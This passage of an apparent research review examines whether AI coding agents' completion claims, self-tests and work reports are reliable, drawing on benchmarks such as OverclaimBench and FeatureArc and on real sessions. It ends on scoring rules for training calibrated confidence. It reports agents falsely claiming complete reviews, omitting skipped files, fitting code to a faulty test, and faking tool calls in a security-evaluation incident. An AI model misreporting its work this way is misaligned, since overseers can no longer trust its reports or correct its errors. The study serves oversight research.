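Most of the difference between Opus 5.5 at 74% and Grok 4.7 at 18% comes from how often they succeed. But the two Claude models' claims are also more informative, because these models more often report that something is missing. Opus 5.5 did so in 68% of its failed steps and Fable 5.1 in 52%, while no other model did so in more than 37%. An overseer would have learned of about two-thirds of Opus 5.5's failures just by reading its final messages. The coding tool does not explain this difference, since DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, Qwen 3.8 Max and MiMo 2.6 Pro ran in the same one, Claude Code.

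These ratios are rough because they are based on only about 240 messages per model. The labels also come from one of the nine models under test. A second round of labelling gave the same result in 94.5% of cases, so the labels are repeatable, but a human reader might not agree with them.

An unqualified claim about a failed step is not always false, either. About a fifth of the steps ask the agent to make code faster, and these pass only if the result is faster than a reference solution. In 88% of the optimization steps that failed, the code was correct but not fast enough, so an agent that reported a correct and much faster function may have described its work accurately. Other steps fail because most verifiers also retest behaviour from earlier steps. A step passed 70% of the time when the previous step had passed and 14% of the time when the previous step had failed. An agent can therefore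 be right that it added what the latest request asked for and still fail because of an old defect. That defect still matters to an overseer deciding whether to accept the code.

### Passing self-tests

A self-written test should be better evidence than a completion claim, because it can fail even when the agent believes the code is right. *FEATUREARC* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) measured how much better, using ten agents and 73 tasks in which a software feature grows over 2 to 10 stages, for 263 stages per agent. Each agent received one specification at a time, worked on its own earlier code, and never learned whether a stage had passed.

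Agents ended 73.8% of the stages on a passing self-test. Of those stages, 52.7% passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour, compared with 50.4% of all stages and 45.2% of those that ended on a failing self-test. The likelihood ratio of a passing self-test was therefore about 1.1, lower than that of an unqualified completion claim in Multi-step SWE. For Claude Opus 5.5, also the strongest agent on this benchmark, the result of the last self-test made almost no difference. Its stages passed the hidden tests 68.6% of the time after a passing self-test and 68.1% of the time after a failing one.

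Task difficulty could hide a useful signal if agents got passing self-tests mostly on hard tasks where their tests were superficial. To check this, Wang and colleagues compared different agents at the same stage of the same task. Across the 161 stages where some agents ended on a passing self-test and others on a failing one, hidden-test pass rates averaged 52.9% for the first group and 47.9% for the second, still a difference of only five points.

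After a failed stage, only 24.5% of passing self-tests were followed by success. The base rate of success had fallen just as far, so the low figure does not by itself show that the tests had become less reliable.

| Previous stage | All stages that passed the hidden tests | Those ending on a passing self-test |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 70.2% | 71.3% |
| Failed | 22.6% | 24.5% |

In both rows the self-test adds one or two points. The outcome of the previous stage makes a difference of almost 50 points, but neither the agent nor an overseer without hidden tests knows that outcome. In 95% of the stages that followed a failure, the agents never noticed the earlier error, and their self-tests rarely went back to earlier stages. They repaired the error in 34 of the 50 cases where they did notice one.

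Failing self-tests were hardly more useful as a warning. Agents ended 367 stages with a failing self-test, and in 321 of these they said the failure was unrelated to their change or had existed before it. Running the same test on the starting code would have shown whether the failure already existed, but agents did this before making the claim in only 23 of the 321 stages. Many of the dismissals may still have been right, since nearly half of the stages that ended with a failing self-test passed the hidden tests for the new behaviour. An overseer can easily ask agents to run this check, and a failure that also occurs on the starting code is no evidence against the patch.

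A passing self-test does little to distinguish successful stages from unsuccessful ones, partly because agents keep working until they have one. Based on the shares above, 77% of successful stages and 70% of unsuccessful ones ended on a passing self-test. If an agent edits its code or its test until the two agree, their agreement mostly shows that the agent finished this process.

### Which tests the agent ran

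Some self-tests are better than others. In *Done, But Still Working*, Yang, Xue and colleagues (2026) recorded about 6,000 runs of eight open-weight models on tasks from SWE-bench Verified, recovered the agents' intermediate patches, and scored them with the hidden tests. They sorted 893 runs by one model, Qwen3.6-27B, according to what the agent's first passing self-test had tested.

| What the agent tested | Share of runs | Patches that passed the hidden tests |
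|---|---|---|
| The file or module that holds the hidden tests | 52% | 72% |
| Other tests in the repository | 21% | 60% |
| Only a script of its own | 5% | 60% |
| Not classifiable | 22% | 70% |

The pass rate was 12 percentage points higher when the agent ran the most relevant tests, but more than a quarter of those patches were still wrong. The agent's copy of the test file lacks the new tests that check the fix, so passing mainly shows that the patch has not broken behaviour the project already tested. The average pass rate across all four rows is about 68%. This is no better than the model's overall success rate, since 66% to 75% of its final patches passed, depending on the set of tasks. The comparison is rough because the final patches include those from runs in which no self-test passed.

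An overseer could not use the first row directly, because sorting the runs this way required knowing where the hidden tests were. Yang and colleagues tried a substitute that counted only passes of tests whose names matched the edited files. This substitute applied less often as a signal for stopping a run, and using it did not lead to better patches.

They also examined a weaker kind of self-test, a script that the agent runs and that finishes without an error. Ending Qwen3.6-27B's runs at the first such success lowered the share of solved tasks by 8.7 points, while ending them at the first pass of the repository's own tests lowered it by at most 3.9 points. Repository tests compare the code's output with a result that someone other than the agent wrote down, whereas a finished script shows only that the code does not crash.

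### Where the expected result comes from

A test compares what the code does with what it should do. When an agent writes the test, the expected behavior comes from the agent's reading of the task. If the agent has misread the task, correct code will fail the test and wrong code will pass.

Multi-step SWE describes one such run. Qwen 3.8 Max was building an email server, and its workspace contained the standard for the command that moves messages between folders. The model wrote a test with the command's arguments in the wrong order. When the code failed the test, the model reversed the correct order in the code to make the test pass. The test therefore led the model to break the code while making it appear to work.

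Zeng and colleagues report that, on the same steps, successful runs differed from failed ones mainly in what the agent checked its work against. On a task to implement TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, a successful run by Claude Opus 5.5 built an independent suite of conformance tests from packages on the machine and fixed the bugs it exposed. A failed run by Gemini 4 Argon tested only against one existing TLS program. In another task, two agents made the same unrequested library upgrade, which changed how the application handled two kinds of web request. Only the agent that compared its version with the original application noticed the change and undid the upgrade. The paper gives no count of such cases, so they illustrate the explanation but don't show how often it holds.

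A test can also cover every requirement and still expect the wrong result. In FeatureArc, agents' tests exercised all the acceptance criteria in 68% of stages, and 55% of those stages passed the hidden tests, compared with 42% where the tests exercised only some criteria. Thorough coverage thus helped more than a passing result did. Wang and colleagues then sampled 60 stages with no earlier failure behind them, in which the agent's tests covered every criterion and passed but the hidden tests failed. The first expectation that the code failed to meet was stated outright in a specification in 34 cases, followed from the specifications in 12, and followed from the existing code in 14. In all 60 stages, the agent therefore had the information it needed, according to the author who classified the cases. In the Django patches studied by Shen, Zhang and Wang, by contrast, the bug report usually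 did not call for the behaviour that the patch got wrong.

The misunderstanding often comes early in a run. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, studied 1,184 failed runs of command-line tasks by seven models in three agent systems. For every run, two people reviewed a language model's draft analysis and marked the error that decided the outcome. In half of the runs this error had occurred by step 7, but half showed no visible sign of it until around step 16. Any test the agent writes in between may rest on the same error. Zhao and colleagues also distinguish failures that show in the agent's behaviour from those that an observer can find only by comparing the work with the requirements. A self-test based on a misreading of the requirements cannot expose the second kind. The reviewers judged in hindsight when each error occurred, and the models, which include GPT-5 and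 Claude Sonnet 4, are now several generations old.

An agent that writes its test before the code cannot fit the test to its solution, but *Confident and Wrong* (Mehta, 2026) found little benefit from this order when it tested GPT-5 on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with five runs per task. Instructing the model to write and run a failing test first left its success rate at 44%. The number of tasks on which it submitted a patch every time and failed every time fell slightly, from 19 to 16. Asking the model to state its understanding of the bug before editing also changed little. If the agent misunderstands the bug, its first test will contain the same misunderstanding.

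Mehta calls these repeated, unannounced failures silent semantic failures and argues that the model rebuilds the same wrong fix each time. On one measure of textual similarity, GPT-5's wrong patches for the same task scored 0.27, compared with 0.01 for patches to unrelated tasks. That comparison makes the evidence look stronger than it is, because any two patches for one task are likely to touch the same files and functions. GPT-5's patches for the same task averaged 0.29 over all tasks, so its consistent failures do not appear to be unusually alike. Defective hidden tests could also cause all five submissions for a task to fail. All four models in the study failed eight of the 50 tasks on every run, and some of these may be among the flawed tasks that OpenAI found in this benchmark.

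A self-test is strong evidence only if faulty code usually fails it. If every correct patch passes a test and 90% of faulty ones do too, the likelihood ratio is 1.1, about what Wang and colleagues measured. If only 20% of faulty patches pass, the ratio is 5, which raises a 35% chance of success to 73%. Raising that 35% to 90% takes a test that at most 6% of faulty patches pass. An overseer can judge a self-test's likely strength by asking where its expected results came from and whether the old code failed it, since a statement that all tests pass includes neither fact.

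### False claims and failures claimed as successes

Published rates of false success are easy to misread because they use different denominators. In *Multi-step SWE*, agents claimed completion in 52% of the steps that failed, and 57% of the steps they claimed to have completed had failed. The first figure is how often agents hide or miss a failure. The second is how often an overseer would be wrong to believe a completion claim, and it depends on how often the agents succeed.

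The share of failures in which an agent claims success can differ greatly from the share of success claims that are false. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 customer-service conversations by eight models in tau2-bench, a benchmark that checks the resulting state of a database. The agents failed in 1,730 of them. In 36% of these failures, the agent's closing message claimed success, for example that it had issued a refund when the database contained none. Because agents succeeded in most conversations, the share of success claims that were false could be as low as 7%, which is the figure if every successful conversation also ended with such a claim.

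In AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents write code to operate simulated email, shopping and payment accounts, both figures are high. Each agent ends by recording a status of success or failure. Two of the four agent designs recorded success all 2,602 times they recorded a status, so Advani left them out. The other two recorded success on 1,425 of the 1,879 failed tasks for which they recorded a status, or 76%. They recorded success 2,014 times overall, and 71% of these claims were false. A success status raised the chance that the task was done only from 24% to 29%. Admissions of failure were far more reliable, since the counts imply that nearly all 454 of them, and possibly every one, were correct. The AppWorld models, such as GPT-4o and LLaMA-3, are old, so current rates probably differ.

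Submitting a patch is also an implied claim of success, and Mehta compared how often four models submitted with how often they succeeded. GPT-5 submitted a patch in every run and succeeded in 44%, so its submissions could not distinguish successful runs from failed ones. Claude 4.5 Sonnet submitted in 97% of runs and succeeded in 65%, and Llama 4 Maverick submitted in 99% and succeeded in 18%. Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted in 70% and succeeded in 50%, so 71% of its submissions were correct.

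The table brings these signals together. A likelihood ratio of 1 means that the signal carries no information.

| Setting and signal | Runs or steps that failed | Failures that had the signal | Signals that were wrong | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step SWE: unqualified completion claim | 65% | 52% | 57% | 1.4 |
| FeatureArc: last self-test passed | 50% | 70% | 47% | 1.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified, GPT-5: patch submitted | 56% | 100% | 56% | 1.0 |
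| SWE-bench Verified, Gemini 3.1 Pro: patch submitted | 50% | 40% | 29% | 2.5 |
| AppWorld: status of success | 76% | 76% | 71% | 1.3 |
| tau2-bench: closing message claims success | 18% | 36% | at least 7% | at most 2.8 |

Gemini's ratio of 2.5 is the highest measured, but it probably does not reflect good self-assessment. On the five tasks where Gemini never submitted, it seems to have run out of steps rather than decided that its work was not good enough, although Mehta describes the missing submissions as honest abstention. A simple detector found it repeating the same commands in a loop on all five tasks, and a rule that flagged runs close to the 250-step limit also caught four of them. Mehta also gave the models bug reports for code that already contained the correct fix. Gemini, like the other three, edited the correct code in most runs, so a submission does not show that the agent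 had first confirmed the bug.

Rates also differ between models and environments. In tau2-bench, the share of failures that agents claimed as successes ranged from 13% for GPT-5.2 to 79% for Qwen3-Max-Thinking, a model trained to reason at length. The share was 45% on airline tasks and 47% on retail tasks, but 3% on telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could also check and change the state of the system. Agents may make fewer false claims when the customer can see that the phone still does not work. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis because only one environment gave the customer this access, it had just 15 false successes, and it differed from the others in other ways.

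Other language models did poorly at telling true claims from false ones, even when given the whole record. Advani had five models judge 295 of the tau2-bench conversations, and the best AUROC was 0.64. That score came after Advani removed the agent's closing message, and four of the five judges did better without it. A simple classifier trained on word counts reached 0.83 on tasks it had not seen. The paper also reports 0.95 for a similar classifier on AppWorld, but for separating false claims from admitted failures. An overseer can already tell those apart from the status field and needs to separate false claims from true ones.

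### What a claim leaves open about the agent's confidence

None of these studies asked the agents how confident they were. An overseer could see the same completion message whether the agent put its chance of success at 55% or 99%. Whether an agent reports completion also depends on its instructions, training and surrounding software. Two of the AppWorld designs, for example, always recorded success. Other research covers reports that conflict with the agent's own record of what it did.

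The same pattern of claims can come from an agent that only partly knows whether its work succeeded or from one that knows but doesn't always disclose its failures. Suppose the first agent has a graded sense of whether its work is right and reports completion whenever this exceeds some cut-off. If that sense follows the normal distributions assumed in the earlier AUROC calculation, claims after 73% of successes and 52% of failures imply an AUROC of about 0.65, somewhat better than that of the numerical estimates reviewing instances gave for finished patches. The second agent would make much the same claims if it knew exactly which steps had failed but reported completion after half of them anyway. Opus 5.5's frequent admissions are similarly ambiguous, since it may be better at detecting gaps or merely more willing to mention them.

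An agent's actions are no substitute for a stated probability of success, because it may keep working without doubting its patch. After Qwen3.6-27B first saw a self-test pass, it ran another 18 commands on average. In the simpler of two agent systems, it then submitted the patch it already had in at least 80% of those runs. When Yang and colleagues asked it at that first pass whether it would submit now, it agreed in only 6% to 7% of 439 cases, although its patch was already correct in well over half of the cases where it carried on. It often ignored the question and issued its next command, so the low rate may reflect a habit of working through a fixed routine.

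An agent's decision to stop is just as ambiguous, because it doesn't always mean the agent thinks its work is correct. In the failed steps of Multi-step SWE where the agent named an unresolved problem, it stopped with a median of 66 minutes left.

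## Agents' work reports compared with the record of what they did

An agent usually gives the overseer a report of its work to justify its self-estimate. For example, it might say that its patch has a 90% chance of being correct, and that it read every relevant file and ran the tests. The estimate is a forecast, which the agent can get wrong in good faith. The report describes what the agent did, so the record of a single run can refute it, whereas one bad patch does not refute the estimate. If the agent said it read a file that it never opened, the report is false even if the patch works.

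A false work report also makes the agent's estimate of its own success less useful. Suppose an overseer has found that patches with an estimate of 90% are usually correct when the agent has read all the code involved. If the agent read less than half of the code this time but reported reading all of it, the overseer will judge the estimate by a track record from runs in which the agent did read everything.

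### Reviews that skip files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) introduces OverclaimBench, a benchmark of how often agents give false accounts of their work. An agent overclaims when it reports, in its final response, an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. Unlike a comparison of completion claims with hidden tests, this definition does not consider the quality of the work. It also ignores the agent's intent.

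In each of five scenarios, the agent reviews a set of files and writes a one-page brief. The researchers planted defects in the files.

| Scenario | Files | Planted defects | Example of a defect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security audit of a billing service | 100 | 4 | The service stores and returns full card numbers |
| Review of a cloud configuration | 100 | 1 | A fraud alarm has its response switched off |
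| Release check of a payments service | 221 | 4 | A function checks permission for only the first of several accounts |
| Review of mathematical proofs | 240 | 3 | A proof contains an incorrect step |
| Planning a software team's next work period | 519 | 3 | A backup job reports success while failing |

Before the experiment, Smyth and colleagues confirmed that a model given only the relevant files reported each defect, and stopped reporting it once they had removed it. They then ran twelve models 20 times on each scenario. Eight proprietary models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, ran in their developers' own command-line tools, and four open-weight models ran in Claude Code. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused the three scenarios that involved code, which left 1,140 runs. All the files in a scenario fit into every proprietary model's context window, so those models did not have to skip any for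 lack of room.

A file counted as read if a tool's output included at least one line found in no other file. Even by this lenient standard, agents left files unread in 67.9% of runs. Targeted searches can be a sensible way to prepare a short brief, so leaving files unread is not misconduct in itself. But the prompts asked the agents to report how they had scoped the review, so they had an opportunity to disclose what they had skipped.

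Claude Opus 4.8 compared the agent's account with the list of unread files in each of the 774 incomplete reviews. In 52.8% of these reviews, the agent explicitly claimed that the review was complete (an explicit overclaim). In another 27.5%, it did not mention the unread files (an omission), and in 19.6% it disclosed them (an admission). Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups, which make up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, misleading.

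| Model | Runs with every file read | Incomplete reviews: explicit overclaim | Incomplete reviews: omission | Incomplete reviews: admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25% | 64% | 19% | 17% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 59% | 0% | 41% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 74% | 2% | 25% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 56% | 40% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 18% | 34% | 56% | 10% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 58% | 37% | 5% |
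| Grok 4.6 | 18% | 10% | 66% | 24% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0% | 55% | 30% | 15% |
| GLM-5.3 | 40% | 52% | 13% | 35% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 40% | 58% | 8% | 33% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 33% | 63% | 22% | 15% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 74% | 9% | 18% |

Some agents reported reading material they had not opened. Claude Sonnet 5 opened one of the 240 proofs but reported that it had read all of them in full. In a release check, Claude Opus 5 reported reading all 221 files, "not a sample". It had opened 175, and the only defect it missed was in one of the other 46.

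Grok 4.6 disclosed the gap in only a quarter of its incomplete reviews, but an overseer who looked only for explicit falsehoods would think it the most honest model. A report can mislead by omission even if every statement in it is true. In one release check, GPT-5.6-terra correctly reported that it had listed and compiled all 221 files, but it did not mention that it had never opened 85 of them.

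These counts also show that an agent's claim of a complete review is weak evidence that it read every file. Agents read every file in 366 runs. If they claimed a complete review in all 366, then 409 of 775 such claims (53%) were false, and the claim's likelihood ratio was 1.9. If they claimed it in fewer of those runs, a larger share of the claims was false and the ratio was lower.

Smyth and colleagues measured these rates under deliberately demanding conditions. Simpler sets of files did not reliably produce the behaviour, so they used larger ones with nested folders and evidence spread over several files. They developed the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models. Five scenarios are also too few to represent agents' work in general, however many times each model repeats them. The labels were stable when the same judge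 assessed every incomplete review eight times. It gave the same label each time in 91% of cases, and most disagreements were between overclaim and omission, which both count as misleading.

### Missed defects and admitted gaps

| Review | Planted defects missed |
|---|---|
| Every file read | 32% |
| Incomplete, explicit overclaim | 58% |
| Incomplete, omission | 42% |
| Incomplete, admission | 77% |

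Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that read every file. Most of this difference comes from not reading the files. Agents reported a defect 83% of the time when they had read all the lines needed to identify it, and 2% of the time when they had not. The false claims gave overseers no reason to look for the missed defects, though they did not cause the misses. The ratio pools all models and scenarios, so it may partly reflect which models overclaimed and how hard the defects were to find in the scenarios where they did.

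Reviews with an admitted gap missed the most defects, but an overseer who reads the admission knows that the review needs more work. Admissions also seem to be reliable. *AgentSWE* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build other agents, compares the builders' final reports with their trajectories, the files they delivered and the feedback they received. Nine reports conflicted with this record, and all nine claimed completion. In one of them, Qwen3.6 called its web-research agent validated and its citations sound, one round after a judge had found no matching citations. None of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure conflicted with the record, but with so few reports, the true share of false admissions could still be as high as 13%.

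Handing part of the work to subagents, other agents that the main agent directs, improved the reviews more than the reporting. Smyth and colleagues required agents to do this in 600 runs of six models and prohibited it in 600 others. With subagents, the share of planted defects that the agents reported rose from 50% to 70%, and the share of runs with unread files fell from 57% to 33%. Among the reviews that were still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%, so an overseer could rely even less on those reports to learn about gaps. But because fewer reviews were incomplete, misleading reports fell from 46% to 30.5% of all runs.

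### Whether agents know that their reports are false

An agent may give a false report without lying, for example when its subagents do the reading and it passes on a claim it never checked. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic acknowledges in its system card for Claude Opus 5, a document on the model's capabilities and risks, that the model can relay subagents' claims without verifying them.

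An agent can also be mistaken about its own checking. Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file with a faulty proof and asked for the usual sign-off. In the runs where it approved the proof, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form without marking the change. It also claimed that every step had a justification, although the file gave one for every step except the faulty one. The researchers suggest, but have not established, that the model recognized a familiar argument and reconstructed it instead of checking the text. If so, the model may have had no sign that its account was false.

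Good faith is harder to assume in a case from real use described in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026), a study by the research organisation Transluce. An agent had to update a set of integration tests. Just before writing its summary for the user, it noted in its reasoning that it had removed one failing test, but the summary listed the integration tests as converted.

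Even this does not show that an agent intended to deceive. According to *why do models task game*, a post on the Alignment Forum, models that cheat more on agentic tasks also more often invent plausible answers to impossible questions, such as questions about a command-line tool that does not exist. Both behaviors could come from a general tendency to produce whatever looks like a good answer, from a common cause such as the developer's priorities, or from deliberate deception, and the correlation does not show which.

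If an agent knows what it skipped, an overseer might learn it by asking. Otherwise, the overseer has to consult a record made by software that the agent cannot alter. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, during a security evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite METR's investigation of the incident, which found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts.

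### Unsupported claims in real sessions

Benchmarks do not show how often agents make false reports in ordinary work. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to search 20,574 real sessions for episodes of misalignment that had materially impeded the developer. Inaccurate self-reporting accounted for 22.6% of the episodes found, not of all sessions or reports.

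Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, call an agent's claim about its work unfaithful if the record contradicts it or if it goes beyond what the record supports. They started with 1,221 of the self-reporting problems that Tang and colleagues had collected and kept those in which a user challenged a claim about the work and the agent then admitted or corrected the error. They sorted 339 claims into four overlapping categories.

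| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69% | After a test with a mock client, the agent assured the user that a plugin would start normally, and it hung on the next attempt |
| Misreported observations | 13% | The agent reported 14 pending to-do files when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12% | The agent blamed one audio component for a silence without isolating the cause |
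| Misattributed evidence | 8% | The agent reported that a fix was in a set of changes that the project had merged an hour before the fix existed |

Few of these claims are false accounts of conduct in OverclaimBench's sense. In the plugin example, the agent had run the test and it had passed, but the test did not support the forecast that followed. Only 13 of the 339 claims misreported whether or when the agent had taken an action, or what that action had changed. Such claims may be more common than this count suggests, because the sample contains only errors that a user noticed. A user will quickly notice a plugin that hangs, but must search the transcript to discover that the agent never opened a file.

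To estimate how common unfaithful claims are, Yang and colleagues drew a separate random sample from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a public collection of sessions between developers and coding agents. One researcher compared 435 work reports with the record, and another verified the labels. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 reports (37.24%), and 100 of those reports contained more than one. The true share for this sample may be higher, because they could not resolve some claims and may have overlooked others. The share may also differ outside SWE-chat, because its developers work in public repositories and chose to share their logs.

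Correcting such a claim took a median of three more user messages and 5.6 minutes of recorded agent time (the means were 4.3 messages and 12.7 minutes). These figures measure only part of the extra work caused by finding an error late. They exclude the time users spent reading, testing and writing, and they cover only errors that users caught.

Software can do much of the checking. Yang and colleagues built FaithDetector, which uses GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the four categories, to extract the claims from a report and compare each one with the record of the work up to that point. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same records and asked it only to find unfaithful claims. They scored both methods on 2,356 claims. The published rates imply that 484 of these were unfaithful.

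| Method | Unfaithful claims found | Alarms that were correct | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 60% | 79% | 80% |
| FaithDetector | 87% | 91% | 93% |

Macro-F1 is the average of two scores, one for faithful claims and one for unfaithful claims. Each score combines the share of claims in that class that the detector found with the share of its labels for that class that were correct. FaithDetector missed 63 unfaithful claims and raised 42 false alarms, while the baseline missed 195 and raised 78. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms occurred because it was too strict. In one case, it rejected a claim that an installation command had created a file because the agent had not confirmed that the file was there, even though the command normally creates it. The researchers caution that their labels may contain some of the same errors as the detector's.

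An overseer could use such a tool to check an agent's stated reasons for its confidence. The tool could not replace tests of the patch, because an agent that misunderstood the task can still describe its work accurately.

### Severe cases and developers' own measurements

Zhang used a language model to judge whether agents had oversold their success, a narrower measure than Yang and colleagues used. Overselling included declaring incomplete work done, overstating certainty and concealing errors. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was blatant and persistent, the transcript contained evidence of malicious intent, or the consequences were significant, such as unreviewed code going straight into a product. Severe overselling occurred in 1.8% of 4,788 SWE-chat sessions and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work.

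The 1.8% is the share of sessions with a severe case. It is consistent with the 37.24% that Yang and colleagues found in the same collection, which is the share of reports with any unsupported claim, even a wrong count. The gap between SWE-chat and Transluce does not show which models are more honest, because the users and tasks also differed. Zhang warns against comparing models even within the data, since each model worked on a different, non-random set of sessions.

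Developers also track false reports of success in their own models. Smyth and colleagues note that Anthropic scores false completion claims in its system cards for the Claude 5 models, and that OpenAI lists overclaiming success among the misaligned behaviours it found in GPT-5.6's coding traffic. OpenAI had earlier traced false claims by its model o3 to graders that rewarded attempts for looking successful. It reported reducing such claims by training on impossible tasks and rewarding admissions of failure.

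The GPT-5.6 models came out after that intervention, yet 93.6% of their incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. The benchmark includes no version of these models without the training, so this result cannot show whether the training had an effect. The situations also differ, because an agent that admits skipping files reveals that it could have done more, whereas one that admits a task is impossible does not.

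### Stated confidence and later outcomes

Reports from real sessions provide almost no evidence on whether an agent's stated 90% confidence predicts success in deployment. The studies above classify claims made in words, users' complaints and whole transcripts, but they do not compare a probability the agent stated with what later happened to the code.

Outcomes are also hard to establish. For SWE-chat, Claude Sonnet 4.6 rated the success of each session from the transcript, a summary of the tool calls and any changes the developer had committed. Its instructions were to weigh the ending heavily and treat a satisfied user as a good sign. A confident report that satisfies the user can therefore raise the rating, which doesn't account for faults that appear after the session. Failures are probably underrepresented too, because sessions whose results the developer abandoned may leave no committed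 log, as Yang and colleagues point out.

A better record would contain the agent's estimate, saved with the patch before anyone reviews it, and the patch's later test results, bug reports and reversals. It would also need to include patches that developers rejected, because leaving them out would omit the estimates for the most obvious failures.

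## Training and recalibrating the estimates

A developer can use a record of estimates and outcomes to train an agent to make better estimates. Unlike recalibration, training can also change how patches rank by estimated chance of success. Some researchers train the agent itself, while others fit a separate predictor that estimates the agent's chance of success from a record of its run.

### A reward for accurate estimates

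In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward. Training an estimate this way requires a proper scoring rule, which is a reward that is highest on average when the agent states the true probability. One example is 1 − (c − Y)², where c is the stated probability and Y is 1 if the work is correct and 0 if it is not. This equals one minus the Brier score of a single estimate.

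| Stated probability | Reward if correct | Reward if wrong | Average reward, true chance 35% | Average reward, true chance 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.27 |
| 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.61 |
| 0.60 | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| 0.90 | 0.99 | 0.19 | 0.47 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.35 | 0.90 |

An agent whose patch has a 35% chance of being correct gets the highest average score by stating 0.35. If it states 0.9, it scores 0.99 when the patch is correct and 0.19 when the patch is wrong, for an average of 0.35 × 0.99 + 0.65 × 0.19 = 0.47.

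Some scoring rules reward an agent for misreporting its chance of success. Suppose the reward is 1 − |c − Y|, where c is the agent's estimate and Y is 1 if the patch succeeds and 0 if it fails. For a patch with a 35% chance of success, the average reward is 0.65 − 0.30c, which is highest at c = 0. The agent would learn to round every estimate down to 0 or up to 1.

A reward for success alone averages 0.35 for this patch, whatever estimate the agent states. Rewarding only the estimate's accuracy would let an agent write a patch that is certain to fail, state 0, and collect the full reward.

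*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) combines the reward for success with the Brier score, as Y − (c − Y)². An agent that states the true probability p then receives p² on average, which is 0.81 for a patch with a 90% chance of success, 0.12 for one with a 35% chance, and zero for one that is certain to fail. Both better work and more accurate estimates therefore raise its reward. The paper proves that this works with the Brier score but not with every proper scoring rule. The logarithmic rule gives ln c for correct work and ln(1 − c) for wrong work. If the developer adds that to the reward for success, an agent that accurately estimates a 35% chance receives about −0.30 on average, less than the zero it would receive for deliberately failing and saying so.

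### What this training did for single answers

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which a model answers by combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so that accurate confidence would have to vary from question to question. They trained one copy with a reward for correct answers only and another with the combined reward. They also trained a separate classifier to predict when the first copy was right. The table's last three columns are averages over six other sets of questions.

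| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy, new tasks | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 54% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| Same model, separate classifier | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 54% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Combined reward | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

The model that was rewarded only for correctness had an ECE equal to its error rate and an AUROC of 0.50, the same scores it would have had if it had stated 100% confidence every time. Its ECE on HotpotQA was lower than the untrained model's because it answered more questions correctly. On the new tasks, where its accuracy hardly changed, its ECE was higher than the untrained model's. However, the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answers had an AUROC of 0.72 on HotpotQA, so the model contained information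 about its errors that its stated confidence did not reflect.

The combined reward lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by about one point and produced much better estimates. On new tasks, the estimates still ranked correct answers above incorrect ones about as well, but the ECE rose from 0.03 to 0.21. The same reward worked less well when Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics, with an AUROC of 0.67 on mathematical tasks and 0.60 on others. Most of the improvement came from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its uncertainty. Adding that analysis to the correctness-trained model reduced its ECE on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward reached 0.09 without it.

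### Scoring every step of a run against its outcome

Hathidara applied the reward 1 − (c − Y)² to the confidence c that an agent stated at each step, where Y is the final outcome of the whole attempt. The agent, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, worked in three environments that don't involve software engineering: ALFWorld, which simulates household tasks in text; TextWorld, a set of text-based games; and WebShop, a simulated online shop.

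The training method, GRPO, has the agent attempt each task several times and compares each attempt with the average for the group. In the version that trains a live agent, each step is credited with

(Y − average Y) + (r − average r),

where r is the reward for that step's confidence. Suppose two of six attempts succeed and the average confidence reward is 0.70. A step that states 0.9 in a failed attempt earns r = 0.19, so its credit is (0 − 0.33) + (0.19 − 0.70) = −0.84. A step that states 0.2 in a failed attempt earns r = 0.96, so its credit is −0.07. Training makes the confident statement much less likely.

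When all six attempts fail, the first term is zero for every step and only the confidence term remains. Low confidence then earns more credit than high confidence from the first step onwards. The agent learns from such groups that the task is hard, but it can't learn what a good attempt looks like because none of the attempts succeeded.

### Training on recorded runs

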